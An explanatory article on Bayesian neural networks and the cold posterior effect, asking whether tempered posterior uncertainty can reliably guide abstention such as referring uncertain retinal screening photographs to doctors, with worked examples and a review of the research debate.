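# Whether tempered Bayesian neural network uncertainty is reliable enough for safe abstention

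## Bayesian neural networks, posterior temperature and abstention

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of a single value for each weight. It averages the predictions of many weight settings, and the average is usually less confident on inputs where those settings disagree. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) traces the approach to work by David MacKay in 1992 and Radford Neal in 1995. Much of its practical appeal is that software with trustworthy uncertainty could abstain on the cases it is likely to get wrong.

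Screening for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, is a typical use. A network takes a photograph of a retina and outputs the probability that the disease threatens the patient's sight. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) describes a set-up in which the software also computes an uncertainty for each photograph. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the automatic diagnosis stands. Otherwise the photograph goes to a medical expert. This referral is a form of abstention, which means withholding an automatic answer or action, either by deferring to a human or by refusing.

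Referring uncertain photographs to a doctor only helps patients if the network's uncertainty is high on the photographs it would misjudge. Many Bayesian networks predict better when researchers sharpen the distribution over weights, but sharpening tends to remove the disagreement between different weight settings that the uncertainty is supposed to measure. A clinic could therefore get better diagnoses on average but become worse at choosing which photographs the doctor should see. Understanding the evidence on whether this happens requires some definitions.

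### From prior to prediction

Write w for the full set of weights, D for the training data (here, photographs with expert labels), x for a new photograph and y for its label. The prior p(w) is a distribution over weights that the designer fixes before training. The usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero, which favours small weights. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the training labels. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

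p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator is the same for every w and only makes the probabilities add up to one, so most papers write that the posterior is proportional to likelihood times prior. To predict, the network averages over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This average is the predictive distribution. For example, suppose only two weight settings, A and B, explain the training photographs at all well, and their posterior probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. On a new photograph, A gives a 0.95 probability of disease and B gives 0.35. The predictive probability of disease is 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.35 = 0.75.

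Ordinary training comes close to keeping A and discarding B. The single most probable weight setting is called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. With a Gaussian prior, finding it amounts to training with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. A network trained this way would output 0.95.

### Approximating the posterior

Real networks have millions of weights, so nobody can compute the integral exactly. Instead, researchers draw a limited number of weight settings from the posterior, or from a substitute for it, and average their predictions. Five methods for doing this are common.

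Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a particle sliding over a surface shaped by the posterior density and records where it stops, with an accept-or-reject step to correct for numerical error. Given enough time, its samples come from the exact posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) needed up to tens of thousands of passes through the training data for one sample, and they spread the work over 512 specialised chips. They offer it as a reference for judging methods that need less computation and do not propose it for practical use.

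Stochastic-gradient sampling takes less compute than sampling methods that use the full dataset at every step. It runs ordinary training steps on small batches of data and adds random noise to each step, so that the weights keep moving around the posterior. Most versions skip the accept-or-reject step, and the choice of batches adds further noise, so the samples are biased by an amount that is hard to determine.

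Mean-field variational inference gives each weight an independent Gaussian and adjusts the means and variances to match the posterior as closely as possible. The standard criterion is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026, *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*). The method doubles the number of parameters to learn and cannot represent correlations between weights.

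The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around a MAP estimate. The Gaussian is wide where the training loss is flat and narrow where the loss curves steeply. Engineers can add the approximation to an already trained network, but it covers only the neighbourhood of one solution.

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Each network is a point estimate, with no distribution over its weights. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes an ensemble as a very rough sample from the posterior, but says that ensembles typically outperform carefully designed Bayesian methods.

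Any experiment on a Bayesian neural network therefore tests the posterior and the approximation together, and a bad result could come from either.

### Temperature in three different places

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, define temperature through an energy, borrowing the language of physics. The energy of a weight setting is low when the setting is probable:

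U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w)

The posterior at temperature T is proportional to exp(−U(w)/T), which is the same as raising both the likelihood and the prior to the power 1/T. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and T below 1 gives a cold posterior, which puts more of its mass on the weight settings that were already most probable. As T goes to zero, the posterior concentrates on the MAP estimates.

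In the toy case, the odds of A against B are 2 to 1. At T = 1/2 they become 2² to 1, or 4 to 1. At T = 1/10 they become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and B becomes negligible. Wenzel and colleagues point out that this overcounts the evidence. Cooling to T = 1/10 treats every training photograph as if it appeared ten times, and it also divides the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten. In stochastic-gradient sampling, the temperature controls how much noise the algorithm injects. Without that noise, and without refinements such as a varying step size, the sampler is a standard training algorithm.

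As Aitchison (2020) explains in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, if the prior and likelihood describe the data correctly, the ordinary posterior already gives optimal decisions, and tempering it should do harm. Yet test performance is best at some temperature T below 1, a finding known as the cold posterior effect.

Likelihood tempering, by contrast, raises only the likelihood to the power 1/T and leaves the prior unchanged. Variational methods often do this, sometimes without much emphasis, by giving less weight to the term that pulls the approximation towards the prior. Aitchison shows that, with Gaussian priors, a cold posterior equals a likelihood-tempered one whose prior variance is T times as large. For example, a cold posterior at T = 1/10 with a prior variance of 1 is the same as a likelihood-tempered posterior at the same T with a prior variance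 of 0.1. Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, also conclude that a cold posterior combines a sharpened likelihood with a tighter prior than the stated one. The difference matters when an experimenter holds the stated prior fixed and varies T, because cooling then both sharpens the likelihood and tightens the effective prior.

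The literature's terminology is inconsistent. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) uses "cold" when the temperature acts on the likelihood alone. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) tempers both the likelihood and the prior and uses the inverse temperature, β = 1/T, so its cold posteriors have β above 1. Below, T always has its first meaning, "cold" means that both terms are sharpened, and "tempered" covers any temperature other than 1.

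Despite its similar name, output temperature scaling has little in common with posterior tempering and does not involve the posterior over weights. A classifier's last layer produces a raw score for each class, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. Output scaling divides all the raw scores by one positive number before the softmax is applied. With two classes, if the score for disease exceeds the score for health by 2, the network reports a probability of disease of 0.88; dividing the scores by 2 lowers it to 0.73. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) describes the usual procedure, which fits the number on held-out data and leaves accuracy unchanged because the top class stays the same. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found this simple method surprisingly effective.

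The two kinds of temperature affect abstention differently. With one network and two classes, output scaling changes every confidence figure but never the order of the photographs, so a clinic that refers its 20% least confident cases would refer the same patients before and after. Cooling the posterior can change the order. If A and B both give 0.8 on a second photograph, its confidence is 0.8 at both T = 1 and T = 1/10. The first photograph's confidence rises from 0.75 at T = 1 to almost 0.95 at T = 1/10. The second photograph is then the more doubtful, and a doctor with time for only one of the two patients would see the second instead of the first.

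### Noise and disagreement

A predicted probability near one half can come from two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to noise or ambiguity in the data, as when a photograph is so blurred that any sensible person would hesitate to label it. Epistemic uncertainty is due to limited knowledge, and more data could in principle reduce it. It can arise when a photograph is unlike anything in the training set, so that weight settings that make similar predictions on familiar images make conflicting predictions on this one.

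The standard way to separate them uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For two classes it runs from 0 bits when one class is certain to 1 bit at fifty-fifty. Band and colleagues write the split as follows, with the averages taken over weight settings:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + mutual information

The left side is total uncertainty, and the first term on the right is the aleatoric part. The mutual information between the label and the weights is the epistemic part, which is zero when all weight settings make the same prediction.

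Two equally weighted models can illustrate this decomposition. If both give a photograph a 0.5 probability of disease, the average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the epistemic part is zero. If the models give a second photograph probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is again 0.5 and the total is again 1 bit. But each model's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the epistemic part, which reflects their disagreement, is 0.53 bits. Someone who saw only the averaged prediction could not tell the two photographs apart.

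Cooling acts on this split directly. For the photograph on which A gives 0.95 and B gives 0.35, the figures (entropies in bits) are:

| T | Posterior weight on A | Probability of disease | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 1/2 | 0.800 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 1/10 | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.002 |

At T = 1/10, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from A itself. The toy case exaggerates this effect because a real posterior can have many separate peaks of similar height. A sampler that visits several of them keeps the disagreement between peaks even when it loses the spread within each. The result then resembles a deep ensemble, which Arbel and colleagues describe as a collection of MAP estimates.

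There is some reason to doubt the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that it is a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the class of models and the input features. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) go further and question both measures, as well as the idea that the two kinds of uncertainty should add up to a total. One of their objections, as summarised in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), is that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. It is 1 bit if half the weight settings are certain of disease and half are certain of health, but only about 0.28 bits if their predictions are spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1, which many people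 would call the more ignorant state.

A clinic can refer photographs without separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Band and colleagues use total uncertainty as their referral score, reasoning that noise and ignorance can both lead to a wrong diagnosis. The epistemic part matters more for unfamiliar inputs, where disagreement between posterior samples is supposed to be the warning sign.

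### Measuring whether the uncertainty is any good

Negative log-likelihood is the most common score. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, averaged over test cases. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label gives 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Lower is better, and confident mistakes dominate the average. Some papers report it with the sign reversed and call it test log-likelihood.

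Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the diagnoses it makes at 90% confidence should be correct. Expected calibration error groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If a bin holds 100 diagnoses made at a confidence of 0.9 and 80 are correct, its gap is 0.1.

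A low calibration error is only weak evidence that a model's uncertainty can guide abstention. Arbel and colleagues note that a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies has a calibration error of zero. About 19% of the retina photographs in Band and colleagues' main test set show sight-threatening disease. A program that assigned a 19% probability to every photograph would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it would miss every sick patient and give no reason to refer one photograph before another. Arbel and colleagues also observe that the calibration advantage of one Bayesian method over an ordinary network is large or marginal depending on whether output rescaling counts as part of the model or the metric.

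Coverage and selective risk measure abstention more directly. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard definitions. The system has a confidence function, often just the highest class probability, and answers only when confidence exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those cases. If a screening program refers 200 of 1,000 photographs and gets 24 of the other 800 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 3%. Varying the threshold produces a risk–coverage curve, and if the uncertainty estimate is useful, risk falls as coverage shrinks. Confidence affects this curve only through how it ranks the cases, so the curve does not measure calibration.

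A designer can fix the coverage and minimise the risk, or fix the risk and maximise the coverage. To get 80% coverage, the designer sets the threshold at the confidence level that 20% of held-out cases fall below. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) started from a target risk. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its method guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of test cases. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the top five. Such thresholds carry over to new cases only if those cases resemble the held-out ones.

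### When to answer and when to refer

None of these measures determines how cautious the system should be, which depends on the losses assigned to errors and referrals. The classical way to set the threshold from these losses is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow. Suppose a correct answer has loss 0, an error has loss 1 and a referral has loss c. If the most probable diagnosis has probability p of being right, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p and referring has a loss of c. Answering therefore has the lower expected loss exactly when p is greater than 1 − c. With a referral loss of 0.1, the program should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds 0.9. With two classes, it should diagnose disease when the probability of disease is above 0.9, declare the patient healthy when it is below 0.1, and refer the patient to the doctor otherwise.

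In medicine, missed cases and false alarms are rarely equally harmful. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general rule, which is to abstain whenever the expected loss of answering is at least c. If c is 0.1, a missed case has a loss of 5 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, the program may declare a patient healthy only when the probability of disease is below 0.02, since 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. The threshold for diagnosing disease is still 0.9.

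Chow's rule is optimal for the true probabilities, but a real system has to use its predictive distribution instead, so calibration matters again, though only near the rejection threshold. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that the rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold a probability falls on. With c = 0.2, the rule accepts a prediction whether its probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Expected calibration error averages over all confidence levels, so it can hide the errors near the threshold that change decisions.

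With a referral cost of 0.1, the program refers the photograph on which A and B disagree to the doctor at T = 1, where the predictive probability of disease is 0.75, and at T = 1/2, where it is 0.83. At T = 1/10 the probability is 0.95 and the program diagnoses disease by itself, although the photograph and the training data are the same. The cold posterior saves the doctor some time if about 95% of patients with photographs like this one have the disease, but it removes a referral the clinic needed if the true share is nearer 75%.

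## The view that the cold posterior effect discredits the Bayesian posterior

If the prior and the likelihood are right, no temperature should give better predictions than T = 1. When networks predict better at lower temperatures, that is therefore a reason to distrust the ordinary posterior, and some researchers conclude that its uncertainty deserves no special trust either. Wenzel and colleagues made the experimental case in 2020 and asked why anyone should approximate the true posterior more accurately if it predicts poorly.

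There were three reasons to expect that averaging over the posterior would predict better than a single estimate. Theorems show that it can, in some cases even when the model is wrong. Averaged predictions had also proved robust in classical statistics, and averaging had worked well for neural networks in deep ensembles.

### Two networks that predict better when cold

The main experiment used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The prior gave every weight a Gaussian with variance 1. Wenzel and colleagues ran stochastic-gradient sampling for 1,500 passes through the data and averaged the predictions of 27 sampled networks. At T = 1, this average classified about 88.2% of test images correctly, compared with 92.2% for a single conventionally trained network. Accuracy and cross-entropy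 (negative log-likelihood) both improved markedly once T fell below 1/10. Even at T = 0.0001, the average beat both the T = 1 posterior and the single network.

The second experiment used a CNN-LSTM, a network for sequences such as text, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. It used 20,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. The best predictions came at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

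In both experiments, cooling also improved expected calibration error and the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. The ordinary posterior was therefore both less accurate and less well calibrated on these test sets. This matters for abstention because it rules out the defence that the ordinary posterior gives up some accuracy in return for better calibrated confidence.

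### Why a low temperature is a problem

Cooling to T = 0.1 counts every training example ten times. The extra copies contain no new information, but they make the posterior narrower.

A simpler problem than a neural network shows how much narrower the cold posterior is than the ordinary one. Suppose a clinic wants to know what share of its patients have a disease, starts with a flat prior, and finds seven cases among its first ten patients. The ordinary posterior for the share has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.13. At T = 0.1, the posterior is the same as if the clinic had found 70 cases among 100 patients, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.045. The clinic has still seen only ten people, so if it used the cold posterior to decide whether it knew enough to act, it would act too soon.

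Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had cooled their posteriors, sometimes by accident. Among those that used stochastic-gradient sampling, Li and colleagues (2016) used a temperature of one over the square root of the number of training examples because of an implementation mistake. Leimkuhler and colleagues (2019) used temperatures below 0.001. Heek and Kalchbrenner (2020) counted each example five times, which is equivalent to T = 1/5, though this was partly justified because they trained on altered copies of each image. Zhang and colleagues (2020) had inadvertently run their sampler at about T = 0.0045 and added a study of tempering when they revised the paper.

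Papers on variational inference had tempered only the likelihood. In these papers, the weight on the prior term plays the role of T. It was 1/2 or 1/10 in one 2018 paper, 1/5 or 1/10 in a 2019 paper, and between 0.00001 and 0.001 in a 2020 paper. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

The question remains open. Arbel and colleagues write in their review that Bayesian networks often need a weakened prior to compete with ordinary ones, and that researchers still debate why. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as a reason to doubt both the inference methods and the priors.

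### The search for an error

A bad result at T = 1 could come from the sampler rather than the posterior, so Wenzel and colleagues spent much of their paper checking the sampler. It treats the weights as particles with momentum, whose kinetic energy should follow a known distribution at a given temperature. They computed this energy for each group of weights and counted how often it fell inside the range that should contain it 99% of the time, which was 98.9% for ResNet-20 and 95.4% for the CNN-LSTM. Without a varying step size and a separate scale for each layer, these shares dropped to 68% and 38%. A second measure, computed from the weights and the slope of the potential energy, should average 1 at T = 1, and it averaged 0.94 and 0.99 for the two networks.

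These two checks are good evidence that the sampler moved correctly within the regions it visited, but weaker evidence that it covered the whole posterior, since a sampler that stayed near one peak could pass both.

The researchers then tested other possible causes one at a time:

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The sampler lacks an accept-or-reject step | Comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on very small networks | Close agreement, with T = 1 best for both |
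| Small batches add noise | Batches of 32 to 256 images | T below 1 best at every size |
| The average contains too few networks | Extrapolation to infinitely many | Cross-entropy of 0.341 at T = 1, still worse than cold |
| Training techniques distort the likelihood | ResNet-20 without data augmentation or batch normalisation | Accuracy of 87.8% at T = 0.019 and 87.1% at T = 1; cross-entropy about equal |
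| The prior is poor | Networks drawn from the prior; other prior variances | Prior clearly poor, but the effect appears at every variance |
| Sampling destroys the benefit of a good starting point | Ordinary training, then sampling, then ordinary training again | Accuracy recovers fully |

The comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was well designed but small. The researchers drew a network from the prior and used it to label 100 artificial data points, so that T = 1 had to be best on average. If the less compute-intensive sampler had performed best at a lower temperature, the cause would have been sampling error. It did not, but the networks had at most three layers of ten units, so the result may not carry over to ResNet-20.

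Removing two training techniques, data augmentation and batch normalisation, gave a less clear result. Data augmentation trains on altered copies of each image, and batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch. Neither fits the usual definition of a likelihood. Without them, cooling improved accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points and did not improve cross-entropy. Wenzel and colleagues called the experiment slightly inconclusive and pointed out that the CNN-LSTM had used neither technique and still performed best with a cooled posterior.

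They also found that the best temperature was lower for larger networks. With simple networks on CIFAR-10, adding layers or widening them strengthened the cold posterior effect. This suggests that the problem is not confined to toy models.

Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that a posterior with a tempered likelihood is the ordinary posterior of a different model, whose likelihood is the old one raised to the power 1/T. If so, a cooled network would still be fully Bayesian. Wenzel and colleagues replied that the new likelihood is not a probability distribution, because its values no longer add up to one. For example, T = 1/2 squares every probability. If a weight setting gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the squares are 0.64 and 0.04, which add up to 0.68. If another setting gives 0.5 and 0.5, the squares are 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 0.5. The shortfall depends on the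 weights, so rescaling the values to add up to one would change the posterior. Adding an extra label that absorbs the missing probability would repair the model, but Wenzel and colleagues considered it "entirely non-Bayesian" to give probability to a label that everyone knows cannot occur.

### The statisticians' reply

The statistician Yuling Yao quickly responded in *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020), doubting that the sampler had reached the true posterior. Yao thought a stronger test would have been to start several samplers from different points and check whether they explored the same distribution.

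Yao also pointed out that even an exact posterior can predict new data worse than an approximation. This happened in a simulated linear regression with 100 data points and 20 coefficients, although the form of the model was correct. The variational approximation was too narrow, so it behaved somewhat like a cold posterior. Yao suggested that the narrowness had the effect of a tighter prior, and preferred to choose a more informative prior openly instead of adjusting a temperature. Bayesian methods are optimal only on average over the prior, so they can do badly on problems that the prior makes unlikely.

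This reply fits what Wenzel and colleagues found about their own prior. When they drew a random ResNet-20 from it, the network usually gave high probability to the same few classes for every CIFAR-10 image, though the classes differed between draws. Someone who held this prior would be almost certain, before seeing any labels, that nearly all the images belong to the same few classes. The first commenter on Yao's post complained that the experiments had tried only priors with fixed scales, although MacKay and Neal had worked with priors of uncertain scale in the 1990s.

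The statisticians are right that these experiments cannot distinguish a failure of Bayes' rule from a failure of the assumptions used with it. Their point defends Bayes' rule, but it is little help to a clinic that has to use one of the posteriors now available. In a postscript to the post, Andrew Gelman accepted that a correct model would justify using the full posterior, but wrote that "the model isn't ever correct".

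### The argument from test metrics

In a later version of the critique, *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors* (Pitas and Arbel, 2023) argues that researchers use the posterior for a purpose for which Bayesian theory offers no guarantee. This argument does not depend on finding a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the sampler.

Their experiments used the Laplace approximation because it behaves simply at low temperatures. As T goes to zero, it shrinks onto one MAP estimate, so the coldest setting is an ordinary trained network. They tempered only the likelihood. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes), SVHN (house numbers) and FashionMNIST (clothing). For each dataset, they trained ten networks, fitted an approximation around each, chose the prior variance from the training data, and made each prediction by averaging the outputs of 100 sampled networks.

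The error rate fell quickly as the temperature T fell and then levelled off, and the coldest setting was almost always the most accurate. Wenzel and colleagues had found that a cold average beats a single network, but here averaging gave almost no gain in accuracy at any temperature. The best temperature for negative log-likelihood was below 1, equal to 1 or above 1, depending on the dataset. Calibration was usually best at a temperature that reduced accuracy, and FashionMNIST was the only dataset where the designer could avoid this trade-off. Data augmentation on the two CIFAR sets did not change the pattern.

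The Laplace approximation covers only one solution, which limits how much averaging could help. Pitas and Arbel also ran the sampled weights through the full network, although their version of the approximation corresponds to a linearised network. This mismatch may cause some of the accuracy loss at higher temperatures. They note, however, that other researchers' experiments with samplers show similar trends.

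Their explanation starts from the difference between two goals. Bayes' rule identifies which weight settings are probable given the training data. A test score measures how well the averaged prediction matches new labels. A guarantee about the second needs a different kind of theorem, and PAC-Bayes bounds are the usual choice. In simplified form, the one they use says that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

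test loss ≤ training loss + (T/n) × [KL + ln(1/δ) + Ψ]

Both losses are averages over the posterior. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior, so it grows as the posterior moves away from the prior. Ψ measures how far training loss and test loss can differ for networks drawn from the prior, and it tends to grow as T falls. Lowering the temperature therefore shrinks the multiplier T/n but enlarges the terms it multiplies.

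The ordinary Bayesian posterior minimizes the right-hand side at T = 1, and the posterior with a tempered likelihood minimizes it at any other T. The inequality holds for every positive T fixed in advance and gives T = 1 no special role. Pitas and Arbel conclude that one should expect to need to tune T when judging a Bayesian model by its test score. As they lowered the temperature, a related bound on classification error fell along with the actual error on all four datasets.

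This shows that T = 1 need not be best, but not that a colder posterior must be better, because an upper bound on the error can fall without the true error falling. The authors concede that such bounds are often loose. The lack of a guarantee also matters less if the model is correct, because the ordinary predictive distribution is then optimal on average over the prior.

Recent statistical work supports the distinction between the two goals but does not favour cooling. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif et al., 2025) studies what happens when no weight setting describes the data correctly. Suppose that setting A describes two thirds of a clinic's photographs best and setting B describes the rest best. As data accumulate, the ordinary posterior typically settles on whichever setting fits better overall, even if a mixture of both would predict better. The paper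 proposes a posterior that targets the mixture directly and keeps probability on both settings. This posterior is wider than the ordinary one, whereas a cold posterior is narrower. A wrong model can therefore be a reason to distrust T = 1 without being a reason to lower T.

Pitas and Arbel took ten networks with similar training and test errors and fitted an approximation around each, using the same data, prior and temperature for all ten. At some temperatures, the resulting error rates varied widely between networks. If the best temperature depends on the training run, tempering cannot simply be correcting a fixed mistake in the likelihood or the prior, and a clinic that retrains its network may have to choose the temperature again.

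### From test scores to abstention

The case against using a cooled network for abstention starts from what the posterior's spread means. A designer states a prior and a likelihood and counts each example once. Bayes' rule then gives the probabilities that someone who accepts those assumptions should assign to the weight settings. If settings with substantial probability disagree about a photograph, that person does not know the diagnosis. This interpretation requires a designer who believes the assumptions. The T = 1 posterior that Wenzel and colleagues tested used a prior that puts nearly all photographs in the same few classes. Nobody believes that, so this posterior, like a cooled one, did not describe anyone's beliefs.

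The argument then assumes that designers choose T to improve the score. The history of quiet tempering supports this assumption, and cooling can improve scores outside classification too. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested five temperatures on software agents that learn simplified Atari games by trial and error. Colder agents performed better over 50 runs, even though such agents depend on their uncertainty as well as their predictions. The paper describes cooling as "deliberately underestimating uncertainty".

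The next premise is that a good predictive score is weak evidence that the posterior's spread is right. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that, with enough data, the temperature of the likelihood hardly affects predictions in models whose posterior narrows around one answer as data accumulate. Suppose someone estimates the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 from 1,000 observations and a flat prior. The posterior variance of the mean is T/1,000, and the predictive variance for a new observation is 1 + T/1,000. Cooling from T = 1 to T = 0.01 makes the posterior variance 100 times smaller but changes the predictive variance by less than 0.1%, which is too little to detect with any realistic test score.

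Choosing T by predictive performance can then give erratic results. In small samples, cross-validation mostly picked one of two extremes, ignoring the data or ignoring all uncertainty about the mean. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) also found that cross-validation and train–test splits can select temperatures that fall into separate clusters. Neural networks never meet the assumptions of the 2024 proof, and temperature does affect their scores. But in the Laplace experiments, tuning T for accuracy usually yields a single network, which is even worse for abstention because there is no disagreement left to measure.

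If these premises hold, a tuned posterior has whatever spread came with the best score, and that spread no longer represents what anyone should believe given the data. Bayesian theory then gives no reason to expect more disagreement among posterior samples on the photographs that the network gets wrong.

That is a serious loss, but the disagreement can still be useful. The members of a deep ensemble can also disagree on hard cases, and any score that ranks the cases well can lower selective risk. A clinic using a network cooled to T = 0.01 would have to check whether high disagreement goes with wrong diagnoses on labelled photographs, including unfamiliar kinds, just as it would for a score with no Bayesian basis.

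## The view that cooling corrects a wrong likelihood or prior

A cooled posterior could still express someone's beliefs if the ordinary posterior rests on assumptions that the person knows to be wrong. Wilson and Izmailov argue this in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*. They write that every model is wrong in some respect, so it would be very surprising if T = 1 were the best setting for any realistic model and dataset. In their view, a designer who knows that the likelihood or prior is wrong, but computes the posterior as if both were right, does not report their honest beliefs. A tempered posterior that allows for the error can be closer to what the designer believes.

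Wilson and Izmailov also reply to the complaint that cooling counts the data several times. They point out that many Bayesians, including MacKay, choose a prior by checking how well it explains the training data, then use the same data again to compute the posterior. This precedent makes using the data twice respectable, but they note that doing so can still make predictions miscalibrated.

If every model is wrong, the best temperature should differ from 1, but this general argument gives no reason for it to be below 1 rather than above. Wilson and Izmailov say that theoretical results are easier to obtain for T above 1. Explaining the cold posterior effect therefore requires a specific error that makes the ordinary posterior too wide. Researchers have looked for one in how people collect benchmark labels, the assumed amount of label noise, data augmentation and the prior.

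### Labels that several people agreed on

Aitchison starts with how the makers of image benchmarks chose their images. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 were told that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out, and Alex Krizhevsky, who created the dataset, then checked every label. ImageNet's makers kept an image only if several online workers agreed on its label.

Aitchison's simplified model of this curation has S people label each image independently, guessing if the image is ambiguous. The image enters the dataset only if all S labels are the same. Let p(y | x, w) be the probability, according to a network with weights w, that one person gives label y to image x. Because the labellers are independent, their probabilities multiply:

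p(all S labels are y | x, w) = p(y | x, w)^S

An ordinary Bayesian network uses the likelihood p(y | x, w), as if one person had labelled each image. The correct expression raises this likelihood to the power S, which is likelihood tempering at T = 1/S.

Suppose five doctors independently label a retina photograph, and one weight setting gives each a probability of 0.8 of labelling it diseased. All five label it diseased with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.328, and healthy with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.0003. In the remaining 67.2% of cases the doctors disagree and the photograph is dropped. Suppose a second weight setting gives a probability of 0.6. One label of "diseased" favours the first setting by 0.8/0.6, or 1.3 to 1, while five such labels favour it by 0.8⁵/0.6⁵, or 4.2 to 1. The posterior is narrower than it would be with one label, but it doesn't overcount the evidence, because there really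 were five labels.

The model also accounts for the missing probability, which Wenzel and colleagues thought could not be assigned to any real label. Here the missing 0.672 is the probability of disagreement, which does occur while people are building the dataset.

The correspondence with cooling is incomplete because a full analysis would also use the rejected photographs, each of which is evidence that the network should be unsure about similar pictures. Benchmark makers usually throw these images away, and averaging over all the images they might have rejected would require knowing the distribution of images in the world. Cold posteriors leave the rejected images out, so Aitchison expects the best temperature to be near 1/S but not equal to it.

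Aitchison tested the idea on galaxy images from Galaxy Zoo 2, each classified by about 50 volunteers. One dataset contained 12,500 galaxies chosen at random, and a curated dataset contained the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most. In each, 2,500 galaxies were used for training and the rest for testing. Cooling changed the test error by a factor of about three on the curated galaxies but by only about 20% on the random ones. Both datasets had the same augmentation (random rotations), so augmentation alone cannot explain the difference, though it may have contributed to the effect in both.

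A second test used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Aitchison trained on these images and tested on the original CIFAR-10 training set. Cooling helped a great deal when training used one label per image, but made little difference when it used all of them. Aitchison concedes that this is unsurprising in one sense, because 50 labels strengthen the likelihood much as cooling does, but points out that a Bayesian is supposed to use all the available labels.

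The most informative experiment added noise to the CIFAR-10 labels. With clean labels, cooling improved the predictions. As the noise grew, the benefit shrank and then reversed, so temperatures near 1 did better than cold ones. Aitchison argues that label noise should have made little difference if the cause were a bad prior over the weights. The result supports any theory in which cooling works because labels are cleaner than the likelihood assumes, so it is not specific evidence for curation.

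Aitchison also tempered the likelihood while training single networks, without posterior sampling, and found an extremely strong effect after removing batch normalisation. Because a single network has no spread to reduce, cooling can only have helped by giving the labels more weight against the prior. At least some of its benefit therefore does not depend on how much posterior samples disagree.

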